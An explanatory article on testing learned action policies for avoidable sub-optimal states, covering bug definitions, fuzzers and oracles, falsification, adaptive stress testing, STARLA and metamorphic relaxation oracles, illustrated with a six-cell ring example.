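# Testing learned action policies for sub-optimal states, and using the tests to select and train policies

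## Policies, runs and what a test of a policy consists of

An action policy is a rule that picks an action in every state of a system. Current policies are usually neural networks that take a description of the present state and return the next action. They play video games, control simulated cars and robots, and solve transport and scheduling puzzles. Their main advantage is speed. After training, each decision takes one evaluation of the network, whereas a conventional planner has to search through possible futures. Their drawback is that nobody can tell from the network's learned weights where the policy will act badly.

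Policy testing is the search for states, called bugs, from which a policy does worse than some other policy could. Much of the work in AI planning, which looks for sequences of actions that reach a goal, comes from a group at Saarland University in Germany and its partners. They set out a general framework in 2022. In a related literature, researchers test policies from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

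### Planning tasks and Markov decision processes

The simplest setting is the classical planning task, which *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser et al., 2022) describes by a finite set of variables, a set of actions, their costs, an initial state and a goal. A state gives every variable a value. An action has a precondition (values required before it can be applied) and an effect (values that it sets), and the goal fixes the values that some variables must have at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a state to the goal, and it is optimal if no other plan costs less. The tester knows all of this in advance, and no action has a random outcome.

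The running example is a ring of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, in which cells 5 and 0 are neighbours. A robot has to reach cell 0 and can step to either neighbouring cell at a cost of 1. As a planning task, the ring has one variable (the robot's position) and twelve actions (two per cell). In the initial state, the robot is in cell 4. The action "step up from 4", for example, has the precondition that the position is 4 and the effect that it becomes 5.

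The ring has few enough states to list, but real tasks have too many. A task with *n* yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states, which is more than a billion for thirty variables.

A Markov decision process allows for chance. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a set of possible initial states, and a transition function that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. Reinforcement learning adds a reward, a number for each pair of state and action, and the policy should collect as much reward as possible. In problems with a goal, the reward is often zero everywhere except at the goal (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023, *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*). The ring becomes a Markov decision process if its floor is slippery, so that a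 step succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. A reward of −1 for each attempted step then replaces the cost.

*ASNets* (Toyer, Thiébaux and colleagues, 2019) covers both settings with one formalism, in which the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. Classical planning is the special case where each action has exactly one outcome.

### Runs and values

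A policy that always picks the same action in the same state produces exactly one run from each state of a classical task. The run ends when it reaches the goal, reaches a state where no action is possible, or returns to a state it has already visited, after which it would loop forever. If the run reaches the goal, its cost is the sum of its action costs. Otherwise, testers set the cost to infinity.

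One example policy on the ring always steps to the next higher number, and from 5 it steps to 0. The best possible policy takes the shorter way round.

| Start cell | Run of the policy | Cost of the run | Lowest possible cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 0 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5, 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

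The third column gives the value of the policy π in each state *s*, usually written $V^\pi(s)$. The fourth gives the optimal value, $V^*(s)$. The two values differ in cells 1 and 2, so those cells are bugs. On the slippery ring, both values are expected costs. Each successful step takes 1/0.9 attempts on average, so from cell 1 the policy's expected cost is about 5.6 and the optimal expected cost is about 1.1.

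The policy's value is much easier to compute than the optimal value. In a classical task, one runs the policy and adds up the costs. If outcomes are random, one runs it many times and takes the average. Finding the optimal value requires solving the task optimally, which is usually infeasible for the tasks people train policies for.

What counts as worse also depends on the measure. If the measure is only whether the robot reaches cell 0, the policy in the table has no bugs. A policy that stepped up from cell 1 and down from cell 2 would have bugs even by this measure, because the robot would move back and forth between the two cells forever.

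### What an average score leaves out

The usual way to judge a policy is to run it from the initial states of a number of tasks and report the share it solves or its average reward. On the ring, this makes the policy look better than it is. From cell 4, the robot passes through cell 5 to the goal at the minimum cost of 2, and it never enters cell 1 or cell 2, however often the run is repeated. Drawing the start cell at random helps somewhat. The average cost over the five non-goal cells is 3, against an optimum of 1.8, but only a tester who knows the optimum can tell that 3 is poor, and the average does not show which cells are responsible.

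Random starts also require many episodes when bad states are rare. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After 300,000 episodes of training, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below a small number ε, a tester needs about 3/ε episodes without a failure, so evaluating this humanoid by random starts could take longer than training it. The researchers trained a second network to predict which starting postures were dangerous, using the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent. Over five agents, the median number of episodes needed to find one fall dropped from 110,000 to 33. The method relies on the weaker versions failing in ways similar to the final one.

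In planning, bad states can be common even when a policy solves every test task. Planning researchers group tasks into domains, families of tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. In Gripper, a domain in which a robot carries balls between rooms, Steinmetz and colleagues tested a policy that solved all 35 tasks and every additional state they generated, but they proved that its plans were sub-optimal for about 90 per cent of those states. Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues (2025), in *On Picking Good Policies*, report a similar case from Miconic, a domain about lifts and their passengers, where policies that solved all 70 test tasks and every generated state were still provably sub-optimal on 47.5 per cent of the states.

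Both examples concern suboptimal plans that still reach the goal, whereas Scanalyzer, another domain in the 2022 experiments, shows outright failures. The policy solved all 50 tasks from their initial states. But when the researchers took a few random steps away from those states, on average 4 per cent of the states they reached were solvable but not solved by the policy. Steering the steps towards states where the policy had long runs raised the figure to 28.5 per cent. Such percentages depend on how the testers pick the states as well as on the policy.

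### The fuzzer, the pool and the oracle

A test of a policy has two parts. A fuzzer, a term from software testing, generates states and collects them in a pool. A test oracle then tries to show that each state in the pool is a bug. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate activities, so that researchers can improve one while holding the other fixed. The two can also alternate, with the oracle examining each new state as soon as the fuzzer adds it.

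The fuzzers in this line of work mostly generate test states by starting from a known state and applying a few random actions. On the ring, three random steps from cell 4 are enough to reach cell 1. In reinforcement learning, the test states are often starting conditions. *Learning from the Test* (2026), for example, reports the total number of sub-optimal starting conditions found. It also divides the space of initial states into a grid and counts the cells that contain at least one such condition, so that many near-identical conditions in the same cell count only once.

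The oracle's task is harder, because deciding for certain whether a state is a bug is as hard as optimal planning. Practical oracles therefore look for proof that a better run than the policy's exists, and don't flag the state if they find none. For example, an oracle might try each possible first step on the ring and let the policy continue from there. From cell 1, going down reaches the goal in 1 step, which proves that the policy's 5 steps are too many. From cell 2, a step down leads to cell 1, where the policy goes the long way round, for a total of 6 steps. The policy's own run from cell 2 takes only 4, so the oracle misses the bug. An oracle that tried all sequences of two steps would find it.

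If the oracle's reasoning is sound, a flagged state is therefore a bug, but an unflagged state may be one too. The flagged share is the fraction of tested states that the oracle flags, here one cell in five. It differs from recall, which is the fraction of true bugs that the oracle finds, here one in two. Computing recall requires knowing the true bugs, which on large tasks usually means optimal planning again.

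### What "black-box" means

Mazouni and colleagues distinguish white-box testing, which uses a network's architecture and weights, from black-box testing, which assumes no information about the network. A black-box tester gives the policy a state and records the action. The same test works for any policy, so a tester can use one pool of states for policies with different internal designs.

The word applies only to the policy. Most of the tests also require a good deal of knowledge about the environment. In the example above, the oracle could not have tried a step down from cell 1 without a map of the ring. Planning researchers have such a map because the task lists every action with its precondition and effect, and their oracles search through it. Eniser and colleagues need only a simulator that returns a next state for a given state and action, and lets the tester place the system in any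 chosen state and fix the random numbers. A tester with a physical robot, or with a simulator that only restarts from the beginning, could not use the method as it stands.

Testing sometimes requires more than black-box access to the policy. In the system of Eniser and colleagues, part of the fuzzing samples actions from the probabilities that the network assigns to them, because purely random actions never reach interesting states in some environments. This requires access to those probabilities as well as the chosen action, but not to the network's weights.

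### ASNets and how they learn from a planner

Most experiments on policy testing in classical planning use Action Schema Networks (ASNets), an architecture introduced in *Action Schema Networks* (2017). An ASNet alternates between action layers and proposition layers. An action layer has one small module for each action of a task, and a proposition layer has one for each proposition, a yes-or-no fact such as "the robot is in the kitchen". An action's module is linked to a proposition's module if the proposition occurs in the action's precondition or effect. Modules for actions that come from the same template, such as "drive from one place to another", share weights. A larger task therefore needs more modules but no new weights, so a network trained on small tasks can act in much larger ones from the same domain.

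Toyer and colleagues train the network to imitate a conventional planner, the teacher. They run the current network on a handful of small tasks, and the teacher continues from each state that the network visited. The training program stores all these states, marks the actions that are best according to the teacher, and adjusts the weights so that the network gives those actions a higher probability. The cycle repeats for up to two hours, or until the network has solved every training task in 20 consecutive rounds. After training, the policy takes the most probable action in each state.

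This procedure can leave bugs in the policy for several reasons. The early stopping rule checks whether the network reaches the goal but ignores the plan's cost. On deterministic tasks, the default teacher guides its search with an estimate that can exceed the true cost, so its plans need not be the cheapest, and a network that imitated it perfectly would copy any excess cost. The training states also lie on or near the paths that the network and the teacher take. On the ring, for example, if cell 4 is the only starting point, a network that has learned to step up would gather no more examples from cells 1 and 2.

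The architecture also limits how far information can travel, because it passes only between linked modules, one layer at a time, and the standard ASNet has just two proposition layers. Toyer and colleagues show that a network of fixed depth cannot choose correctly between two long corridors when the goal lies at the far end of one of them. A large ring poses the same problem. Far from the goal, a cell's surroundings look alike on both sides, so a shallow network with one template for stepping up and one for stepping down would favour the same direction everywhere, which is wrong on half the ring. Toyer and colleagues get round this by feeding the network extra information from a planning heuristic. Steinmetz and colleagues tested ASNets without these extra inputs, so the limit fully applied to their policies.

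ASNets are also slow. Steinmetz and colleagues found that a typical decision takes at least 0.2 seconds, and runs often have hundreds of steps, so checking a single state can take a minute or more. They allowed five hours to fill a pool of at most 200 states and ten hours to examine it. Other architectures have received less attention. Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues added policies based on graph neural networks, which operate on a task's objects and the relations between them, in *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (2024). But Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann again ran their experiments on ASNets in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (2026).

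## From finding failures to defining avoidable sub-optimality

Researchers had tested controllers in simulators for years before anyone defined a bug as a state where another policy could do better. In the older tests, the tester defines what counts as a failure, such as a collision, and searches the simulator for a run that contains one. This is easier to set up than a comparison with the optimal value, but the tester may blame a policy for a failure that no policy could have prevented.

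### Searching for runs that end in failure

Falsification is the search for a run that violates a formal requirement, which is a formula about quantities that change over time, such as "the distance to the car ahead always stays above 2 metres". A run's robustness is a number that measures how far the run is from violating the formula. A run whose smallest distance is 5 metres has a robustness of 3. If the smallest distance is 1.5 metres, the robustness is −0.5 and the run violates the requirement. An optimisation program varies the simulator's inputs to try to make the robustness negative.

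*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) applied falsification to an automatic emergency brake that perceives its surroundings through a neural network. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Akazaki, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to choose the inputs. More recently, *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) describes how falsification can help train policies that steer ships.

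Adaptive stress testing also takes into account how likely a failure is. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, consider a system that acts among random disturbances, such as wind, sensor noise or the movements of other drivers. A probability model gives the likelihood of each disturbance. A search program then chooses the disturbances, and its task is to find the most likely sequence that ends in a failure:

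$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that } s_T \in E$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step *t*, $s_t$ is the state of the simulation, *T* is the last step and *E* is the set of failure states. If one collision takes three disturbances of probability 0.1 each, and another takes two of probability 0.01 each, the program should rank the first higher because it is more likely (0.001 against 0.0001).

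Lee and colleagues solve this by reinforcement learning. At each step, the search program receives the logarithm of that step's probability as a reward. It also receives a bonus if the run ends in a failure, or a penalty that grows with how far the run was from a failure. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole run's probability, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most likely one. The researchers used the method to look for near mid-air collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended it to cars.

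### STARLA

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) presents STARLA, a search method for testing policies trained by reinforcement learning. The paper was submitted in June 2022, the month Steinmetz and colleagues published their framework. STARLA uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, recombines and alters them, and retains those with the best scores. Each candidate is a run of the policy, and a run is faulty if it contains a state that breaks a safety requirement.

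The search begins with 1,500 runs from random starting states. STARLA then groups similar states. The tested policies estimate the future reward of every available action, and STARLA sorts these estimates into intervals of fixed width. Two states belong to the same group if their estimates for each action fall in the same interval.

The program creates new candidates in two ways. In a crossover, it cuts a run at a random point, looks for another run that passes through the same group of states, and swaps the remaining parts of the two runs. This requires no simulation, so the result may be a run that the policy would never produce. In a mutation, the program slightly changes one state, for example the angle of a pole, and lets the policy continue from there in the simulator.

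The search uses three scores to select runs. It favours runs with a low reward, runs in which the policy rated its chosen actions only slightly above the next best ones, and runs to which a separate classifier gives a high probability of failure, based on the groups of states they visit. After at most ten generations, the program replays the best candidates and keeps the failures it can reproduce.

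Zolfagharian and colleagues tested STARLA on two standard control problems. In Cart-Pole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart and fails if the cart leaves its track. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb the hill on its right, and the policy fails if the car crosses the left border. With the same number of executed runs, STARLA found on average 2,367 faulty runs in Cart-Pole, against 1,789 for random testing, and 466 against 390 in Mountain Car. This comparison leaves the 1,500 initial runs out of the number executed. Including them reduces STARLA's lead from 32 to 25 per cent in Cart-Pole and from about 20 to 11 per cent in Mountain Car.

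The policies were easy to make fail. About a third of the random runs in Cart-Pole ended in a failure, which Zolfagharian and colleagues attribute to the standard reward because it does little to discourage leaving the track. They also acknowledge that random testing might find more failures in simple environments where simulation is fast. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of other methods, supports this with its finding that random testing outperformed many of the specialised fuzzers on simple tasks.

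It is also unclear whether the policy would produce all these faulty runs by itself. When the policy chose a different action during the replay, the researchers replaced the state it observed with the recorded state, and discarded the run only if the policy still chose a different action. They defend this by arguing that the two states were usually very similar and that real sensors are imprecise. Mazouni and colleagues say one of the method's main weaknesses is that recombined runs are hard to keep realistic.

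### Failures that no policy could avoid

Zolfagharian and colleagues also used the faulty runs to learn rules that describe when a policy fails. One rule for Cart-Pole covers runs where the cart is close to the right border while the pole leans strongly to the right. In their words, "the agent has no choice but to push the cart to the right", and the cart leaves the track. The policy may have made a mistake earlier in the run, but a tester who starts a run in this state learns little about the policy from the failure.

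Steinmetz and colleagues raise a general objection to searching for failures. A failure is not the tested policy's fault if no policy could have avoided it, given how the environment behaved. Such tests therefore make sense only if the system's design guarantees that failures are avoidable. They directed the objection at falsification and adaptive stress testing, but it applies equally to STARLA.

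Researchers in adaptive stress testing already knew that tests can find unavoidable failures. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment. Such a collision is almost always possible in a simulator, which is partly why they search for likely failures. This helps if the unavoidable failures are improbable, but they can also be likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method tends to find unavoidable failures in practice, such as a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car.

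They remedied this by counting a collision only if the car had broken the formal driving rules known as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for more than a chosen share of the run. They compared the two definitions on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Under the original definition, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. Under the new one, it had behaved improperly in every collision counted, usually for more than a quarter of the run. However, this remedy requires suitable rules for each application, and a broken rule doesn't prove that the car could have avoided the collision by obeying it.

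A second system can provide better evidence that a failure was avoidable. In differential adaptive stress testing, Lee and colleagues run the tested system and a baseline system in parallel simulators and search for failures that occur only in the tested one. If the baseline gets through the same disturbances safely, the failure was avoidable. They used this method to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS.

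Testers of learned policies later adopted similar checks. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that fails to deliver its packages. Its policy may be flawed, or a new pallet may have blocked every path. The paper's tool, AIProbe, gives the same task to a search-based planner and attributes the failure to the robot only if the planner succeeds. Kang and colleagues count a crash only if an independently trained policy completes the task from the same starting conditions.

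In both checks, a rival's success proves that the task was possible, but the task may still have been possible if the rival fails. For example, AIProbe's planner searches only to a limited depth, so it can miss a long solution and wrongly attribute the failure to the environment.

### Bugs, gaps and testing objectives

Steinmetz and colleagues built the comparison into the definition of a bug. They also judge states rather than sequences of disturbances. A state *s* is a bug in a policy π if

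$$|V^\pi(s) - V^*(s)| > 0,$$

that is, if the policy's value differs from the optimal value. The size of the difference is the gap, which is 4 in cell 1 and 2 in cell 2 for the ring policy that always steps up.

The values depend on the testing objective, the measure by which the tester judges the policy. Steinmetz and colleagues use two objectives in their experiments. With the cost objective, the value is the cost of the run, as on the ring, and lower is better. With the goal-reaching objective, the value is 1 if the run reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and higher is better. A solvable state from which the policy never reaches the goal is a qualitative bug. If the policy reaches the goal, but at more than the lowest possible cost, the state is a quantitative bug.

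These definitions deal with the objection about unavoidable failures. Suppose a wall encloses the robot in cell 3. Every policy then has infinite cost and a goal-reaching value of 0, so none does better than the tested one, and cell 3 is not a bug.

The same holds for safety. The tester sets the value to 1 if the run avoids the failure and to 0 if it doesn't. A bug is a state where the tested policy has the value 0 but some other policy has the value 1, so the failure is avoidable. Steinmetz and colleagues point out that earlier work checked only whether the tested policy had the value 0.

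The definition also covers random outcomes. The value can be an expected reward, for example, or the share of runs that reach the goal.

The testing objective may differ from the training objective. A car's policy has to learn both to arrive quickly and to avoid collisions, but a tester may reasonably check only for collisions, because avoiding them is essential and nobody expects a learned policy to find the fastest route every time. Similarly, reaching the goal can be the minimum requirement for a policy that should also keep costs low. The test can also be stricter than the training. For example, a tester may check whether ASNets achieve the lowest possible cost, even though their teacher doesn't always find the lowest-cost plans.

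Whether a failure was avoidable can depend on the objective. In Cart-Pole, the policy near the right border "has no choice" only if it must keep the pole upright. Zolfagharian and colleagues count leaving the track as a failure but treat a fallen pole as a normal end of the run. Under that objective, a policy might do better by letting the pole fall while the cart is still on the track.

### Why the definition covers whole runs

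A state can be a bug even if the policy's action there is optimal, because the value depends on everything that happens afterwards. In the earlier example of the policy that loops forever between cells 1 and 2 of the ring, the step from 2 to 1 is optimal, since the shortest path to cell 0 goes through cell 1. But cell 2 is still a bug, because a run that starts there never reaches the goal.

Steinmetz and colleagues considered a local definition, by which a state is a bug if the action chosen there belongs to no optimal policy. Only cell 1 would then be a bug, since the wrong decision happens there. They rejected this definition because a policy can still fail even if, in every state, it chooses an action that belongs to some optimal policy.

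The loop on the ring shows how this can happen. Under the goal-reaching objective, steps have zero cost, so a policy is optimal if it reaches cell 0 by any route. Always stepping up is optimal, and so is always stepping down, so neither stepping up from cell 1 nor stepping down from cell 2 is a bug by the local definition. But a policy that does both moves back and forth between the two cells and never reaches cell 0. Planning researchers call such a loop a zero-cost cycle.

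Steinmetz and colleagues trace the problem to the Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. In the loop, the policy's steps only imply that cells 1 and 2 have the same value. Both values could be 1 or both could be 0, and checking single decisions doesn't reveal which. The same difficulty arises under the cost objective if some actions are free, and when the objective is to maximise the probability of reaching a goal.

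If every action has a positive cost, an optimal step always reduces the remaining optimal cost, so a policy that takes only optimal steps can't loop. The local definition would then work for the cost objective, and it would correctly identify cell 1.

A drawback of the broader definition is that a bug shows only that something goes wrong later in the run, not which decisions are responsible. Steinmetz and colleagues left the search for those decisions to future work, and safety-testing researchers later defined such decisions as faults.

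### What bounds on the optimal value can prove

To confirm a bug, a tester has to show that the gap is greater than zero, usually without knowing the optimal value. Planning research offers many ways to bound it. An optimistic bound *h*(*s*) is never worse than the optimal value, and a pessimistic bound *H*(*s*) is never better. For costs, this means

$$h(s) \le V^*(s) \le H(s).$$

The lower bound *h* typically comes from a simplified version of the task. The upper bound *H* comes from a plan that works but may not be optimal. Planning researchers have developed many lower bounds, but Steinmetz and colleagues proved that lower bounds alone can't confirm bugs.

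An upper bound on the optimal cost confirms a bug when it is below the policy's cost, because the gap is then at least $V^\pi(s) - H(s)$ (Proposition 8). In cell 1, the policy that always steps up pays 5. Suppose the tester knows only the roundabout plan 1, 2, 1, 0, which costs 3. The optimal cost is then at most 3, so the gap is at least 2. The true gap is 4, but a gap of 2 is enough to confirm the bug. A plan that costs 5 or more would not confirm it.

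A lower bound can't replace the plan. Every cell except cell 0 is at least one step from the goal, so 1 is a valid lower bound in all of them. If the policy's cost is 5 and the lower bound is 1, the optimal cost could be anything from 1 to 5, so the gap could be anything from 0 to 4. In cell 3, for example, the policy's cost is 3 and the lower bound is 1, but the optimal cost is also 3. A tester who took the difference of 2 for a gap would wrongly report a bug.

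Lower bounds can, however, show that a state is not a bug. If the lower bound equals the policy's cost, the policy is optimal from that state. Under the goal-reaching objective, the optimistic bound is a dead-end detector, which recognises some states from which the goal is unreachable. If the policy fails from a state that the detector recognises, the failure was unavoidable.

### Comparing a state with a second state

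A fuzzer usually creates a test state *s* by changing an earlier state $s_0$, so the tester could also compare the two. If the policy does much worse in *s* than in $s_0$ while the task has become only slightly harder, the policy must be making a mistake. Steinmetz and colleagues call *s* a fuzzing-bug relative to $s_0$ if the gap in *s* is larger than the gap in $s_0$. On the ring, cell 1 is a fuzzing-bug relative to cell 2 because the gap is 4 in cell 1 and 2 in cell 2.

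Every fuzzing-bug is a bug, since a gap that has grown must be greater than zero. But a bug may be a fuzzing-bug relative to one state and not another. Cell 2, for example, is a bug, and it is a fuzzing-bug relative to cell 3, where the gap is zero, but not relative to cell 1. Even when a suitable second state exists, a fuzzer may not be able to reach the test state from it.

The gap can widen in three ways (Proposition 9):

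- The policy's value gets worse, by more than the optimal value changes in either direction.
- The optimal value gets better, by more than the policy's value changes in either direction.
- The policy's value gets worse and the optimal value gets better by the same amount.

The last case has no practical use because the tester would need to know exactly how much the optimal value changed. Bounds can cover the other two cases.

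For a policy that gets worse, the tester needs an upper limit on the change in the optimal value (Proposition 10). The bounds provide one:

$$U(s,s_0) = \max\big(|h(s)-H(s_0)|,\; |H(s)-h(s_0)|\big)$$

If the policy's cost rises by more than *U*, the state is a fuzzing-bug. Suppose the fuzzer moves the robot from cell 4 to cell 1, and the policy's cost rises from 2 to 5. The lower bound is 1 in both cells. The tester has a plan of cost 2 for cell 4 and the clumsy plan of cost 3 for cell 1. The two differences are 1 and 2, so *U* is 2. The policy's cost rises by 3, which is more than *U* and confirms the bug.

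But the plan of cost 3 would have confirmed the bug without any comparison, since the policy's own run from cell 1 has cost 5. Without this plan, that run would give the best known upper bound in cell 1. *U* would then be 4, and an increase of 3 would no longer be enough.

When the optimal value improves, the tester needs to show that it improved by more than the policy's value changed (Proposition 11). Suppose a policy's run has cost 10 from $s_0$ and cost 9 from $s$. The tester has a lower bound of 8 on the optimal cost from $s_0$ and a plan of cost 4 from $s$. The optimal cost has fallen by at least 4, but the policy's cost has fallen by only 1, so $s$ is a fuzzing-bug. Again, the comparison with $s_0$ was unnecessary, because the plan of cost 4 already shows that the policy's run of cost 9 is sub-optimal.

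Theorem 12 shows that whenever a comparison with a second state confirms a bug, the upper bound for *s* alone confirms it too. The proof assumes that the tester has found nothing better than the policy in *s* ($H(s) \ge V^\pi(s)$) and derives a contradiction for each test.

In the first case, the policy's cost rises from $s_0$ to *s*. Its cost in $s_0$ is at least $h(s_0)$, because $h$ is a lower bound on every policy's cost. Its cost in *s* is at most $H(s)$, by assumption. The rise is therefore at most $H(s) - h(s_0)$, which is one of the two differences in *U*. It can't exceed *U*, so the test fails.

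The test for an improved optimal value requires $H(s) < h(s_0)$. The policy's cost is again at least $h(s_0)$ in the old state and at most $H(s)$ in the new one, so it falls by at least $h(s_0) - H(s)$. But the test succeeds only if the cost changes by less than this amount, which is impossible.

Steinmetz and colleagues also argue that no other combination of these bounds would work. Within this scheme, a tester can therefore confirm a bug only by finding something better than the policy, such as a lower-cost plan. Lower bounds can still speed up the search for such a plan, because a planner can use them to abandon partial plans that can't improve on the policy's cost.

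The theorem assumes that the tester knows the policy's exact value. If outcomes are random, estimates of that value also have sampling error, so a small difference between the policy and its rival may be due to chance.

The result also applies only to methods that rely on these bounds alone. Other knowledge about a task can make confirmation much easier. For example, if every action can be undone and the fuzzer started from a solvable state, every state it reaches is solvable. Any of these states from which the policy fails to reach the goal is therefore a bug.

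## Testing reinforcement learning policies with easier states and rival policies

Eniser and colleagues use another kind of knowledge about a task, which of two states is easier. Their method, π-fuzz, compares how a policy does in a state *s* and in an easier state *s*′. If the policy succeeds in the harder state but fails in the easier one, the failure was avoidable. The tester doesn't need a planner or the optimal value.

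Suppose the robot on the ring has a battery. Starting in cell 1 with enough charge for three steps, a policy steps down and reaches cell 0. With enough charge for four steps, the same policy steps up, goes the long way round and runs out of charge in cell 5. Extra charge can't make the task harder, because the short route still works, so the state with more charge is a bug.

### Why a failure in the easier state is a bug

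The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a technique for checking programs when nobody knows the correct output. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect and checks whether it does. Earlier researchers tested driving networks with rules such as "slow down by 25 per cent if it rains". Such a rule specifies how a single decision should change, so the tester has to know what good driving looks like. With π-fuzz, which evaluates whole runs, the tester needs to know only which state is easier.

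A state *s*′ relaxes a state *s* if, for every policy, some policy succeeds from *s*′ whenever the first one succeeds from *s*. In a random environment, this must hold for every possible sequence of random events. Let the value *V* be the probability that a run avoids failure. If the tested policy π does worse in the easier state, then

$$V^\pi(s') < V^\pi(s) \le V^*(s) \le V^*(s').$$

The tester observes the first inequality. The second holds because no policy does better than an optimal policy, and the third follows from the definition of a relaxation. The policy's value in *s*′ is therefore below the optimal value there, so *s*′ is a bug.

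This agrees with the result of Steinmetz and colleagues that a tester has to find something better than the policy. Here the tester uses the policy's own run from the harder state, since a run at least as good must be possible from the easier state.

The test does not flag a policy that succeeds in the easier state and fails in the harder one. It also misses a bug if the policy fails in both states. *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models* (Enişer, 2025) describes such tests as checks of hyperproperties, which are requirements on several runs taken together. A crash from the easier state *s*′ violates the requirement only if the policy succeeds from the harder state *s*.

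### Fixing the random events

Comparing failure probabilities takes many runs from each state, so Eniser and colleagues also define the seed-bug, which takes fewer runs to test for. A simulator's random seed is a number that determines all its random events. A policy's failed run is a seed-bug if another policy would succeed under the same seed.

A seed-bug doesn't always reveal a bad decision. A driver may change lanes to avoid a likely collision and then hit a car that rarely appears in the other lane. Under that seed, staying in the original lane would have avoided a crash, but it would have been the riskier choice on average. In a deterministic environment, the two kinds of bug are the same.

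The oracle creates easier or harder variants of each state in the pool. It comes in three versions:

- The basic seed-bug oracle examines pool states where the policy fails. It tries up to 500 harder variants under the same seed and flags the pool state if the policy succeeds in one of them.
- The extended seed-bug oracle examines pool states where the policy succeeds. It tries 500 easier variants and reports each one where the policy fails.
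- The bug oracle compares failure probabilities, which it estimates from 50 runs per state. It flags a pool state if the estimate for a harder variant is lower.

The oracle makes only one small change at a time because a good policy is unlikely to fail in a much easier state, and a policy that fails in a pool state is unlikely to succeed in a much harder one.

### Three games and their relaxations

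Eniser and colleagues tested the method on three games and wrote the relaxations by hand. The last column of the table gives the number of seed-bugs that the basic oracle found in a 24-hour test, averaged over eight repetitions.

| Game | Task | Easier variant | Harder variant | Seed-bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Reach the end of a two-lane road without a collision | Remove a car ahead | Add a car at a safe distance | 71.2 |
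| Lunar Lander | Land a spacecraft on its legs | Lower the ground | Raise the ground, within a safe limit | 59.1 |
| Bipedal Walker | Walk across uneven ground without falling | Smooth the ground | Roughen the ground | 13.3 |

The policies were well trained. The Highway policy had an average reward of 21, out of a maximum of about 30. The Lunar Lander policy averaged 175 out of 200, and the Bipedal Walker policy averaged 302, where reaching the end is worth 300.

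The proof holds only if the relaxation meets the definition. In Highway, the argument is simple, because a driver can make the same decisions with one car fewer on the road. The other two relaxations are plausible, but Eniser and colleagues don't prove that either meets the definition. For example, a lower surface gives the lander more time, but also exposes it to the random force of its engines for longer.

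Writing relaxations for each new environment takes some work but often requires very little knowledge. Eniser and colleagues also suggest relaxing a state by adding resources or postponing deadlines. Eisenhut and colleagues later automated the comparison of states for classical planning.

### How many bugs the oracles found

Highway is small enough for Eniser and colleagues to compute which states are bugs, so they could compare their oracles with perfect ones. The basic oracle found 71.2 of 79.8 seed-bugs on average, a recall of 89 per cent. The bug oracle flagged 553.2 states, compared with 588.7 true bugs. There are many more bugs than seed-bugs because a policy can succeed under the one seed the fuzzer picked and still fail too often under others.

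Eniser and colleagues also compared the basic oracle with two simpler ones. The first flags every failure. In Lunar Lander, a search from the states where the policy had failed showed that at least half of the failures were unavoidable, so counting every failure as a bug would have at least doubled the number of bugs. The second assumes that the policy shouldn't change its decision when the task gets easier. It flags a state if the policy succeeds in a harder variant of it but takes a different first action in that variant. This assumption can be wrong because several actions may be good, so they counted only the states that the oracle flagged correctly. It found only 40.3 seed-bugs in Highway.

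The extended oracle found many more seed-bugs in all three games. However, many of them may stem from the same weakness, because the oracle tries 500 slight variations of each state that the policy solves.

The fuzzer's settings also affect the number of seed-bugs found. By default, π-fuzz adds a state to the pool only if it differs enough from every state already there. Without this filter, the basic oracle found 336.2 seed-bugs in Lunar Lander instead of 59.1, because the pool filled faster. However, these seed-bugs were closer together.

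Chance can mislead the bug oracle in a way that doesn't affect the seed-bug oracles. Suppose that even the best policy fails in one run in ten from some pool state, and that the tested policy fails equally often there and in all the harder variants. The pool state is not a bug. But the tested policy will probably fail about five times in 50 runs from it, and the oracle has 500 harder variants in which to find one where the policy happens to fail less often. If all runs are independent, the oracle wrongly flags the state about 99 times in 100. The risk is smaller if the harder variants do cause more failures. Eniser and colleagues considered 50 runs reasonable for their games and left better statistics to future work.

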